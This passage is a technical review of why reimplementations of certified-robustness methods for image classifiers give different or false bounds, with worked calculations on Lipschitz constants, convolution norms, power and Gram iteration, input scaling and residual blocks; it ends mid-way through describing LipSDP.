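# Failures to reproduce published bounds on neural-network robustness: common causes found in independent reimplementations

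## What a robustness bound is and what it means to reproduce one

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as an image, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. A robustness bound measures how far someone could change the input before the answer might change. Researchers publish such bounds for single inputs, whole test sets and training methods, and use them to rank methods. Many of the bounds rest on mathematical proofs, which is unusual in a mostly experimental field. This complicates reproduction, because a program can apply a correct proof incorrectly.

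### Adversarial examples and perturbation size

Interest in such bounds goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used optimization to find very small changes to correctly classified images that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. The search succeeded on every sample for every network studied, and the altered images, which the paper named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise does much less damage. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, whereas directed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

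Any claim of robustness therefore has to state which changes it covers. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change covered, and it can't be interpreted without a norm (a rule for measuring the size of a change) and an input scale. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The maximum norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that an L2 perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 steps of the usual brightness scale, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 can change every pixel by a tenth of the range, so on a digit of 28 by 28 pixels its L2 size can reach 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

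The input scale is just as easy to get wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) states in a footnote that its ε refers to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Many programs rescale images again before the first layer, and someone who applies the published ε after that step is testing a different claim.

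### Lower bounds from certificates, upper bounds from attacks

A certificate is a computed guarantee that no change to an input, up to a given size, alters the network's prediction. The largest size that a method certifies for an input is that input's certified radius. If the certificate is valid, the nearest adversarial example lies outside this radius, so the radius is a lower bound on the network's robustness at that input.

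An attack is a search for an adversarial example. If it finds one, the size of the change is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the network. A failed attack establishes very little, because an adversarial example may still exist. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight for which a standard gradient-based attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts found no adversarial example at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search at the same ε then found a change that made the network classify the image as a two.

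Papers usually report these results over a test set. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also receive a certificate at a given ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. Certified accuracy has to include correctness because a certificate establishes only that an answer is stable, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A network that is confidently wrong on an input can still receive a certificate for it.

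Certificates come from either certifiers, which compute a radius from a formula, or verifiers, which take a network, an input and an ε and try to prove or refute robustness at that ε. A complete verifier finds a counterexample whenever one exists, but for common networks this problem is NP-complete, so verifiers often run out of time. Gowal and colleagues gave their solver ten minutes per input, fell back on a simpler method, and counted any input still undecided as open to attack. This is conservative, but it makes the published figure depend partly on the time limit and, presumably, on the speed of the machine.

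A method or program is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also uses the term "vacuous" for a certifier that certifies nothing. A vacuous certifier is sound, so soundness alone does not make a certifier useful. The opposite failure is a false certificate, which is issued for an input that has a differently classified neighbour within the certified radius.

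### The Lipschitz certificate, step by step

Many certifiers use a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the constant is 3, changing the input by 0.1 changes the vector of output scores by at most 0.3.

The usual way to bound this constant goes layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Between two inputs x and x′ the bias cancels, and the outputs differ by W(x − x′). The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so it is the layer's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. Between linear layers stands an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. A change of size d therefore leaves the first layer no larger than ‖W₁‖·d, leaves the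 next no larger than ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·d, and so on. The product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for AlexNet, an influential image network of the time. Its eight weight layers had bounds between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to about 790,000. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

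To get from L to a certificate one needs the margin, the gap between the network's highest class score and a competing class score. Suppose the input changes by at most ε. The score vector then moves by at most Lε. For the answer to change, the winning score must fall by some amount a and a rival must rise by some amount b, until a + b has used up the margin. But a and b are two components of a vector no longer than Lε, so a² + b² ≤ (Lε)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2·Lε. An input is therefore robust at ε whenever

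margin > √2 · L · ε

for the closest rival. Dividing by √2·L gives the certified radius, margin/(√2·L). Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this condition and built a training method on it.

The factor of √2 applies to the Euclidean norm. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, where the factor is 2 raised to the power (p − 1)/p for the norm of order p, which gives 2 for the maximum norm. Someone who switches to the maximum norm but keeps the √2 gets radii 41% larger than the theorem allows. The layer constants also change. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains that, in the maximum norm, the weights in a single row of the matrix determine the constant.

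The whole calculation can be done by hand for a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two classes and no biases. The first layer doubles the first input and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. After the ReLU, the last layer multiplies the first hidden value by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, so its spectral norm is 1.5. Hence L = 2 × 1.5 = 3. The input (1, 0.4) becomes (2, 0.4) in the hidden layer and produces the scores (3, 0.2). The margin is 2.8, and the certified radius is 2.8/(1.414 × 3) ≈ 0.66. Because the network is so small, plane geometry also gives the exact distance to the nearest point where the predicted class changes, which is about 0.92. The certified radius is therefore valid, but more than a quarter smaller than the exact distance.

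Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper condition, which replaces the spectral norm of the last layer (and the √2) with the length of the difference between the two weight rows that produce the competing scores. Here the rows are (1.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), their difference has length 1.58, and the radius becomes 2.8/(2 × 1.58) ≈ 0.89. Both radii are valid. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) finds that the standard certificate is the best possible one if only the Lipschitz constant is known, but the sharper condition also uses knowledge of the last layer. Two programs could therefore both implement "the Lipschitz certificate" correctly and still disagree on this input by a third.

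On real networks the slack can be very large. For a small digit classifier with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, while the median adversarial perturbation an attack found was 0.97, about eighty times as large. Most of this gap came from the bound on the Lipschitz constant, which they estimated to be about forty times too high. After training designed to keep the constant low and the margins wide, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, and the perturbations an attack could find were typically 1.72 times the certified radius. So a Lipschitz bound is usually informative only for networks trained with the bound in mind, and a published figure depends on both the network and the bounding method.

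Because L is in the denominator, underestimating it inflates the radius, so the certificate needs an upper bound on L. Programs approximate spectral norms numerically, most commonly with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below.

### Interval bounds and randomized smoothing

Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues developed into a practical training method, suits the maximum norm. It replaces each input value x with the range from x − ε to x + ε and pushes the ranges through the network. For a linear layer, the program sends the midpoints through as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights; for ReLU, it applies the function to both ends. If the lowest possible score of the right class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the input is robust. In the small network above, with ε = 0.5, the score of the first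 class stays between 1.5 and 4.5 and that of the second between 0 and 0.45, which is enough for a certificate. The ranges widen quickly in ordinary networks because the method ignores how values within a layer vary together, but training against the bound keeps the ranges narrow. Networks trained this way often get much better results under the bound used in training than under any other. For that reason, Gowal and colleagues computed their published error rates with a separate exact solver, and anyone who repeats the work with interval bounds alone should not expect to get the same figures.

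Randomized smoothing instead builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times and taking the majority vote. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the base network returns the top class with probability at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, and p exceeds one half, the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that radius is about 0.64. Because p can't be computed exactly for a neural network, the program estimates it. In their standard set-up, 100 noisy copies picked the likely winner and another 100,000 gave a lower confidence limit on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was wrong. The guarantee is statistical and covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The number of copies also limits the radius, to roughly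 4σ at 100,000, so a reproduction that uses fewer copies will miss the largest radii even if it is otherwise correct.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and retraining

Researchers define "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) builds on definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, under which "reproducibility" means that another team gets the result with the original code and data, and "replicability" means that it does so with its own code or data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes a tradition that swaps the two words, and cites a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell such terms apart. For robustness bounds, it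 is clearer to describe what the second team did than to use either word.

A rerun executes the original authors' code again on the same or similar hardware. It tests whether that code, with the released weights and settings, produces the published numbers, but not whether the code computes what the paper describes. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out that sharing code and data makes matching results more likely, but that those results may still be wrong. Desai and colleagues go further and argue that repetition by outsiders who do not examine the experiment adds almost nothing to its trustworthiness.

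A reimplementation is a new version of the method, either written from the paper or ported to another framework. It tests whether the paper's description is complete, and whether the result depends on something in the original program that the paper leaves out. An independent version is unlikely to repeat a bug in the original code, but it will repeat a mistake in the theorem.

Retraining means training new networks with a published method and measuring their robustness. This tests the claim that the method tends to yield networks of a certain quality, and the results can depend heavily on chance. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which 16 training runs of one small network, with the same settings, ended at accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%. A certificate, however, applies to one fixed set of weights. If retraining gives a network with lower certified accuracy, that may be strong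 evidence against the training method, but it does not affect the validity of the original network's certificates.

None of these activities tests soundness directly. Doing so requires finding a counterexample within a certified radius, or checking the proof and the program.

### What a failure can mean

People use "failed to reproduce" to describe different kinds of results. The simplest is a figure that does not match the published one. The cause may be an error on either side, or a difference in ε, input scale, time limit, random seed or choice of test images. For example, Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 images sampled from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and reported 49% at a radius of 0.5. The standard error for a sample of that size is about two percentage points, so another team using its own sample of 500 could get a result a few points away even if neither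 team made a mistake.

A reproduced figure can also match the published one when the guarantee is false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, rescaled a network's weights to expose a bug in a published certifier. The certifier then reported 98.42% verified robust accuracy, although they found adversarial examples within the certified distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Rerunning the certifier on that network should give 98.42% again, which would count as a successful reproduction by the usual standard.

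Sometimes the code needed to reproduce a study cannot be made to run. Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, got only part of a certification toolkit working, after a long struggle with outdated packages, graphics drivers and memory. Such a failure is evidence about software upkeep, but not for or against the results of the tests that never ran. Whether code runs also depends on the time and help available. Desai and colleagues describe a study of code from 601 computer systems papers, in which 32.3% could be made to run with little time and no help, and 54.0% with ample time and the original author available.

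When both figures exist and disagree, the direction of the gap matters more than its size, because overestimating L only loosens the bound, while underestimating it can produce a false certificate. In the same small network, the true distance is 0.92 and the standard certificate, which uses L = 3, gives 0.66. A program that mistakenly set L to 6 would report a radius of 0.33, which is a poor bound but a valid one. A program that set L to 2 would report 0.99 and rank above the correct program in a table sorted by certified radius, but its certificate would be false. The input (0.09, 0.56) is only 0.92 away and produces the scores 0.27 and 0.28, so the other class wins.

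Attack results are read the opposite way. If a second team attacks the same network and gets a lower accuracy than the paper reports, the paper's figure was too optimistic. A higher accuracy probably means that the second team's attack was weaker.

A sharper formula can legitimately raise a certified figure above the published one, as the step from 0.66 to 0.89 did, so a higher figure does not prove an error. If the guarantee is deterministic, certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack, for the same network, inputs and ε, is a contradiction, and so is a single adversarial example inside a certified radius. Randomized smoothing allows some false certificates. With a 0.1% failure chance per input, up to ten in 10,000 would be consistent with the method. Confirming even one of them takes further sampling, because the smoothed classifier's own answer is an estimate.

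## Calculations: how implementation choices change a bound on the same weights

Two programs that load the same weights and the same image compute the same scores and therefore the same margin. The certified radius is margin/(√2·L), where L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. L depends on how the program bounds each layer, how it combines those bounds, and what units it assumes for the input. Papers often describe these choices in a single sentence or leave them out. Because the layers' constants multiply, overestimating each one by 5% makes L 63% too large after ten layers.

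### Convolutions and the reshaped kernel

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is a linear map, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the matrix that represents it. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 image, that matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, while a 3×3 kernel holds only 36,864 numbers. Some programs therefore flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and use the spectral norm of that smaller matrix instead.

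Many libraries run convolutions in two steps, and the shortcut is tempting because it matches the second. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes them: the program copies out the window of pixels around each position, then multiplies the copies by the reshaped kernel. The copying can also lengthen vectors, which the norm of the reshaped kernel doesn't account for. With a 3×3 kernel, each pixel lands in up to nine windows, so the vector of copies can be √9 = 3 times as long as the original.

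A one-channel 3×3 kernel whose weights all equal 1 becomes a row of nine ones when reshaped, and that row has norm 3. The convolution itself has a larger norm, which depends on the padding. With circular padding, where a window that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge, an image of constant brightness produces output pixels that are nine times the input pixels, and the norm is exactly 9. With zero padding, where pixels outside the image count as zero, the outputs near the edges are lower, and the norm is (1 + 2cos(π/(n + 1)))² for an n×n image, or about 8.95 for n = 32. A program that uses 3 as the norm gives a radius about three times as large as the theorem allows. With five such layers, the radius is about 240 times as large.

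Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, prove that with zero or circular padding, the convolution's norm is at least the reshaped norm and at most √(hw) times the reshaped norm, for a kernel of height h and width w. Multiplying the reshaped norm by √(hw) gives a safe bound. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) had already extended this kind of bound from circular to zero padding. The corrected bound can be loose. If the only non-zero weight in a 3×3 kernel is a 1 in the centre, the layer copies the image and its norm is 1, but the corrected bound is 3.

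Grishina and colleagues tighten the bound by replacing the norm of the reshaped kernel with a norm of the kernel as a four-dimensional array. This norm is defined as a maximum over complex vectors, but a programmer who sees that all the weights are real might well use real vectors. The paper gives a kernel for which the calculation with real vectors falls below the true norm.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found an exact way to compute the norm of a convolutional layer with circular padding. Their method pads the kernel with zeros to the size of the image, takes a two-dimensional Fourier transform for each pair of input and output channels, and collects the results into one small matrix per frequency. The layer's norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. For the kernel of ones, the maximum is at frequency zero, where the transform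 is the sum of the weights, 9. Sedghi and colleagues called the reshaped norm a useful heuristic for regularization, but "often quite different" from the true norm.

Their two-line program is written for arrays that store the kernel's height and width first and the channels last, but other code stores the channels first. Given the kernel of ones in that order, the program transforms the wrong axes and returns 3 instead of 9, without an error message.

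Papers also disagree about which norm is used in Miyato and colleagues' influential spectral normalization (2018), which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of their norm. Brau and colleagues describe the estimate as the norm of the convolution itself. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) and *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram, 2024) describe it as the norm of the reshaped kernel. Reimplementations that follow these different descriptions will produce different networks, whose layer norms can differ by a factor of up to three.

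### Power iteration

Even with the right matrix W, a program can underestimate the spectral norm if it stops power iteration too early. Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, because the part of the vector along that direction grows fastest. The estimate is the length of Wu, where u is the current unit vector. The spectral norm is the greatest length Wu can have for any unit vector u, so every estimate is too low until the process converges.

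Suppose W has singular values 10 and 9, and the starting vector has length 1 with a component of 0.1 along the top direction. The other component is then √0.99 ≈ 0.995, or 9.95 times as large. Each step multiplies that ratio by (9/10)² = 0.81, so after ten steps it is 1.21. The estimate is

√((10² + 9² × 1.21²)/(1 + 1.21²)) ≈ 9.42

Stopping power iteration too early can inflate a certified radius. Suppose it estimates a layer's spectral norm as 9.42 when the true value is 10, which is about 6% too low. If eight layers have the same error, the product of their norms is too low by a factor of (10/9.42)⁸. Because the radius is inversely proportional to that product, the program overstates it by about 61%. In this example, ten more iterations per layer would bring each estimate to 9.98 and reduce the overstatement to 1.6%.

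Two papers could also both report "ten steps of power iteration" and get different results because their implementations differ. The version that Delattre and colleagues print combines the newest vector with one from half a step earlier. On this example it gives 9.37 after ten steps, and compounding that error over eight layers overstates the radius by 69%.

Such errors also occur with ordinary random starts, not just unlucky ones like the example's. Delattre and colleagues ran power iteration on 100 random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. The estimates were 3.3% too low on average after ten steps and 0.14% after 100. Full convergence took more than 2,000 steps, and up to 5,000 in some runs. An error of 3.3% in each of eight layers would overstate the radius by about 30%.

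Power iteration can also make a valid upper-bound formula return a value that is too low. Singla and Feizi's formula reshapes an h×w kernel in four ways, takes the smallest of the resulting norms and multiplies it by √(hw). Delattre and colleagues applied it to ResNet18, using 50 steps of power iteration to estimate the norms. For one layer it returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. That layer has a 1×1 kernel, so √(hw) is 1 and the formula has no slack to offset the error. In the 3×3 layers, the same numerical error would usually go unnoticed.

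Some training methods use power iteration to hold each layer's norm at a target, and people then take the target as the layer's constant. When Delattre and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with the four-reshapings bound, ten steps of power iteration and a target of 1, the largest layer norm after training was 1.1. A certificate that assumes 1 for that layer overstates robustness by 10%. Tobler and colleagues warn that power iteration does not guarantee soundness, so they avoided it in their certifier.

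### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues proposed Gram iteration as a replacement that approaches the norm from above. It changes the matrix itself instead of a vector. Each step replaces the matrix G by its transpose times G, which squares every singular value. The program then takes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and also of the sum of the squared singular values. Finally, it takes a root to undo the squarings. After s squarings, with m = 2^(s+1), the result is

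(σ₁^m + σ₂^m + …)^(1/m)

where the σ are the singular values of the original matrix. The sum includes σ₁^m, so the result cannot be below σ₁. As m grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum and the excess disappears.

For singular values 10 and 9, Gram iteration gives 13.45 with no squaring, then 11.34, 10.46, 10.11 and 10.01 after one to four squarings. It has no random start. Stopping early makes the radius too small, but the certificate stays valid. On the random matrices, Gram iteration converged in fewer than 15 steps. Brau and colleagues recommend it for certification for this reason.

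Repeated squaring makes the singular values grow so fast that a largest value of 10 becomes 10⁶⁴ after six squarings, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers. The published program therefore shrinks the matrix at every step and records the scaling. A reimplementation has to undo all of this scaling at the end, and Delattre and colleagues stress that the result is otherwise no longer an upper bound. The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding error.

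### Padding and stride

For convolutions, the 2023 version of Gram iteration works on the same small matrices as Sedghi and colleagues' method, so its guarantee covers only circular padding, while most image networks use zero padding. In the example with the kernel of ones, the circular norm (9) is above the zero-padded norm (8.95). For other kernels it can be below, because the circular formula evaluates the kernel's response only at evenly spaced frequencies, and the true peak can lie between two of them.

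Delattre and colleagues provide a real case in their layer-by-layer table for ResNet18, which lists one layer at 4.39 by Gram iteration with circular padding and 4.41 by power iteration with zero padding, although their text states that their bound was always above the reference value. Gram iteration overestimates the norm and power iteration underestimates it, so numerical error cannot explain this gap, and the zero-padded norm must be larger. The difference is only half a percent. They also found that the gap between the paddings grows with kernel size and shrinks with image size.

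Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extended Gram iteration to zero padding directly. They also derived a factor that turns the circular bound into a zero-padded one:

(1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), with α = 2^t·⌊k/2⌋/n

for a k×k kernel, an n×n image and the t-th matrix in the Gram sequence. With k = 3, n = 32 and t = 3, the factor is 1.04. The printed α looks too small by a factor of two, however. The proof relies on a sampling theorem in which α is twice the degree of a polynomial divided by n, and it gives the degree as 2^t·⌊k/2⌋. With α doubled, the factor would be 1.09, and this is the safer value to program.

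Programs often use different algorithms for different strides (the stride is the number of pixels the window moves at a time). *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) documents this in the library DEEL.LIP, which uses the exact circular method for stride 1 and power iteration for larger strides. A network that mixes strides can therefore have some layers whose constant is exact (for circular padding) and others whose constant may be too low. Ignoring the stride would be safe, because a layer with a larger stride computes a subset of the outputs of the same layer with stride 1, so an upper bound for stride 1 still holds.

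Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested several methods that are supposed to bring a convolutional layer's norm down to 1. Only their own method reached the target in all four combinations of kernel size, padding and stride they used. Part of the reason is that a method may compute singular values that no small kernel can have. Sedghi and colleagues, for instance, lower the singular values, which can spread the kernel over the whole image, and then cut the kernel back to its original size. They found that the resulting norm was often close to the target, which is good enough for regularization but not for a certificate.

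For a whole network, the choice of method can change the bound by many orders of magnitude, even on the same weights. Delattre and colleagues (2023) bounded the Lipschitz constants of several networks trained on ImageNet and divided each result by a reference bound that used power iteration for zero padding. For VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, Gram iteration gave 1.14 times the reference, the four-reshapings bound 24 times, and a fast closed-form bound 4.9 billion times. For the much deeper ResNet152, the closed-form bound was about 3 × 10⁹⁶ times the reference. The very large bounds are safe because they overestimate the constant, but they are too loose for a certifier to certify any input.

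### Input scale

Many networks first subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the constant. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies every difference between two images by 4, so the constant of the whole system is four times that of the layers that follow. A program that leaves this factor out of the constant computes a radius in rescaled units. A radius of 0.66 in those units is 0.165 in the original pixel units, so reading it on the original scale overstates the robustness fourfold.

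Colour images usually have a separate standard deviation for each channel, and the smallest one determines the constant. With standard deviations of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, the factor is 1/0.2 = 5. A programmer who uses the average, 0.25, gets a factor of 4 and overstates the radius by a quarter.

Readers can usually infer the intended pixel scale from the published value of ε. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) certify colour images at ε = 36/255, which only makes sense for pixels between 0 and 1. Delattre and colleagues (2024) print what appears to be the same value as 0.141. The decimal form doesn't show the scale, and someone who applies 0.141 after dividing the pixel values by 0.25 tests a perturbation of only 9/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

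### The square root of 2

Leaving √2 out of margin/(√2·L) increases every radius by 41%. In the two-input network from the previous section, the margin was 2.8 and L was 3. Without the √2, the radius is 0.933, and the certificate is false because the nearest point where the answer changes is 0.921 away.

The mistake is easy to make because some correct formulas have no √2. A two-class classifier may produce a single score and choose the class by its sign. If that score has Lipschitz constant L, the radius is its absolute value divided by L. A program can also bound the difference between scores i and j directly. If that difference has constant Lᵢⱼ, the condition is margin > Lᵢⱼ·ε. Or the program can bound each score separately and use Lᵢ + Lⱼ in place of Lᵢⱼ. If every score has constant 1, the sum is 2, and using √2 instead again overstates the radius by 41%.

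Fazlyab and colleagues compared these options on networks trained with their method. They computed each one in two ways: by multiplying the layers' norms, and with an improved method that also uses the fact that the activation function never decreases. For the network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average bounds over all pairs of classes were:

| Bound on the difference between two scores | Product of layer norms | Improved method |
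|---|---|---|
| Lᵢⱼ, computed directly | 266 | 64 |
| Lᵢ + Lⱼ | 1,285 | 213 |
| √2·L | 2,760 | 420 |

All six are meant as upper bounds on the same quantities, but the largest is 43 times the smallest. At ε = 1.58, the reported certified accuracy was 63.37% with the improved direct bounds, while barely 1% of the test images received a certificate with the textbook bound, the product of layer norms. A team that reimplemented the training perfectly but used the textbook bound would probably conclude that the method had failed.

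### Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a few layers called the branch. If the branch has Lipschitz constant B, the block's constant is at most 1 + B. A program that only multiplies the layers' norms omits the addition and uses B alone. For B = 0.5, it uses 0.5 instead of 1.5 for each block, so after ten blocks it overstates the certified radius by a factor of up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

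The constants of successive blocks multiply, so a network with constant L before a block has a constant of at most L × (1 + B) after it. The appendix of the 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues gives L + B instead. With L = 10 and B = 3, that formula gives 13, but the correct bound is 40. A network that multiplies its input by 10 and then adds three times the result to the result has a constant of exactly 40.

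The error is probably only in the paper's text, not in its code. Under the printed rule, the closed-form bound for ResNet18 could be at most about 28 times the reference bound, which is the largest ratio for any single block when calculated from the paper's layer norms. The published ratio is 3 × 10¹⁰, which requires multiplying across blocks. Rerunning the original code should therefore give the published figures, but a reimplementation that follows the appendix would not, and it could produce false certificates.

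The rule 1 + B is safe but often loose. For x − ReLU(x), it gives 2, while Fazlyab and colleagues' improved method finds the correct constant, 1. The looseness matters most for blocks designed to have constant 1 by subtracting a carefully scaled branch. Delattre and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 27 such layers. The rule can give as much as 3 for each layer, and 3²⁷ is about 7.6 trillion, so a correct general-purpose program would certify practically nothing for this network.

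### Batch normalization and pooling

After training, batch normalization multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(vᵢ + ε′), where γᵢ is a learned scale, vᵢ is a stored variance and ε′ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of these factors. Delattre and colleagues (2023) remark that people rarely include it in the network's constant. Leaving it out can make the computed radius too large or too small. With γ = 1 and a variance of 0.04, the factor is 5, and the radius is five times too large. With a variance of 4, the factor is 0.5, and the radius is half what it should be.

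The small constant ε′ can also matter. For a channel with variance 0.001, the factor is 31 if ε′ is 0.00001 and 22 if it is 0.001. If someone ports a network to another framework and computes the bound with that framework's default ε′, while the network itself keeps the old value, the bound could be wrong by 41%. By coincidence, a missing factor of √2 causes about the same error.

Programs often fold batch normalization into the preceding layer by multiplying each output channel's weights by that channel's scale factor. Suppose a layer's first output is 4 times its second input, and its second output is half its first input. If batch normalization scales the first output by 2 and the second by 0.25, the combined layer has norm 8. A program that mistakenly applies the factors to the input channels turns both nonzero weights into 1, so it computes a norm of 1. Because the radius is inversely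 proportional to the norm, it comes out eight times too large.

Correct folding can also make a valid bound much tighter. If the factors are 0.25 and 2 instead, the folded layer has norm 1, but multiplying the separate constants gives 4 × 2 = 8. Both methods are valid, so two careful programmers could get bounds that differ by a factor of eight. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues control the norm of the convolution and batch normalization together, because controlling the convolution alone does not limit the learned scales.

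Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, causes a milder disagreement. With 3×3 windows and stride 2, a pixel can appear in four windows, so the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at most √4 = 2. Delattre and colleagues (2023) print a rule without the square root, which gives 4. That bound is valid but looser than necessary, and it halves the certified radius.

### Error signatures

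When two programs disagree on the same weights, the pattern of the disagreement can help to identify the cause.

| Error | Claimed radius | Size in the examples above | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the reshaped kernel | too large | up to 3 times per 3×3 layer | grows with depth; absent for 1×1 kernels |
| Power iteration stopped early | too large | 6% per layer | varies between runs; shrinks with more steps |
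| Gram iteration stopped early | too small | 1% per layer after three squarings | same in every run; shrinks with more steps |
| Circular formula for zero padding | either | about 0.5% in one layer | grows with kernel size; shrinks with image size |
| Input scaling left out | too large | 4 times | same factor for every image |
| √2 left out | too large | 41% | same factor for every image |
| √2·L instead of direct bounds on score differences | too small | 7 to 10 times on MNIST | factor depends on the classes |
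| Skip connection left out | too large | 3 times per block | grows exponentially with the number of blocks |
| Generic rule for blocks built to have constant 1 | too small | up to 3 times per block | almost no certificates |
| Batch normalization left out or misapplied | either | 2 to 8 times | depends on the learned scales and stored variances |

Comparing ordinary accuracy won't reveal any of these errors if the program computes the bound after training, because the bound does not affect the network's outputs. If training uses the bound, an error changes the weights but may barely change the accuracy. Sedghi and colleagues limited the norms of a residual network once with their exact method and once with the reshaped kernel. The best accuracy was the same, with a limit of 0.5 on the exact norm and 0.2 on the reshaped one. These limits are consistent with the theory, since a reshaped norm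 of 0.2 allows a true norm of up to 0.6.

Delattre and colleagues (2023) found much the same when they trained ResNet18 on small colour images with different bounds. Accuracy was 93.3% without control of the norms, between 93.3% and 93.5% with three of the bounds, and 90.7% with the closed-form bound. The closed-form bound overestimates the norms so much that training restricts some layers too tightly. A severe overestimate of L was therefore visible in the accuracy, but underestimates, which are more dangerous, are hard to detect this way.

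These errors change certified accuracy, but underestimating L raises it, so a more reliable test is to build the full matrix of a small layer and compute its singular values directly. Sedghi and colleagues checked their program this way. For a single-channel 3×3 kernel on an 8×8 image, the matrix is only 64×64.

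## Counterexamples to published theorems and estimators

Careful programming can prevent the errors in the previous section, but not errors in the published mathematics or the mistake of treating an estimate as a bound. In these cases, a faithful reimplementation reproduces the published numbers and still overstates robustness. This happened with LipSDP, which relied on a false lemma, and with CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant from random samples.

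### How LipSDP works

Multiplying the layers' norms is wasteful because it assumes that every layer stretches its input by the largest possible factor at the same time. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced this waste with semidefinite programming, a form of optimization in which a matrix must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. Their method, LipSDP, uses the fact that the slope of common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh stays between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by a, its output changes by some d between 0 and a, so

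d(a − d) ≥ 0

For a network with one hidden layer, the program looks for the smallest ρ, and a non-negative multiplier λᵢ for each neuron i, such that

(output change)² + 2·Σ λᵢdᵢ(aᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ ρ·(input change)²

for every input change and every choice of the dᵢ. The sum is never negative in a real network, so the inequality still holds without it, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

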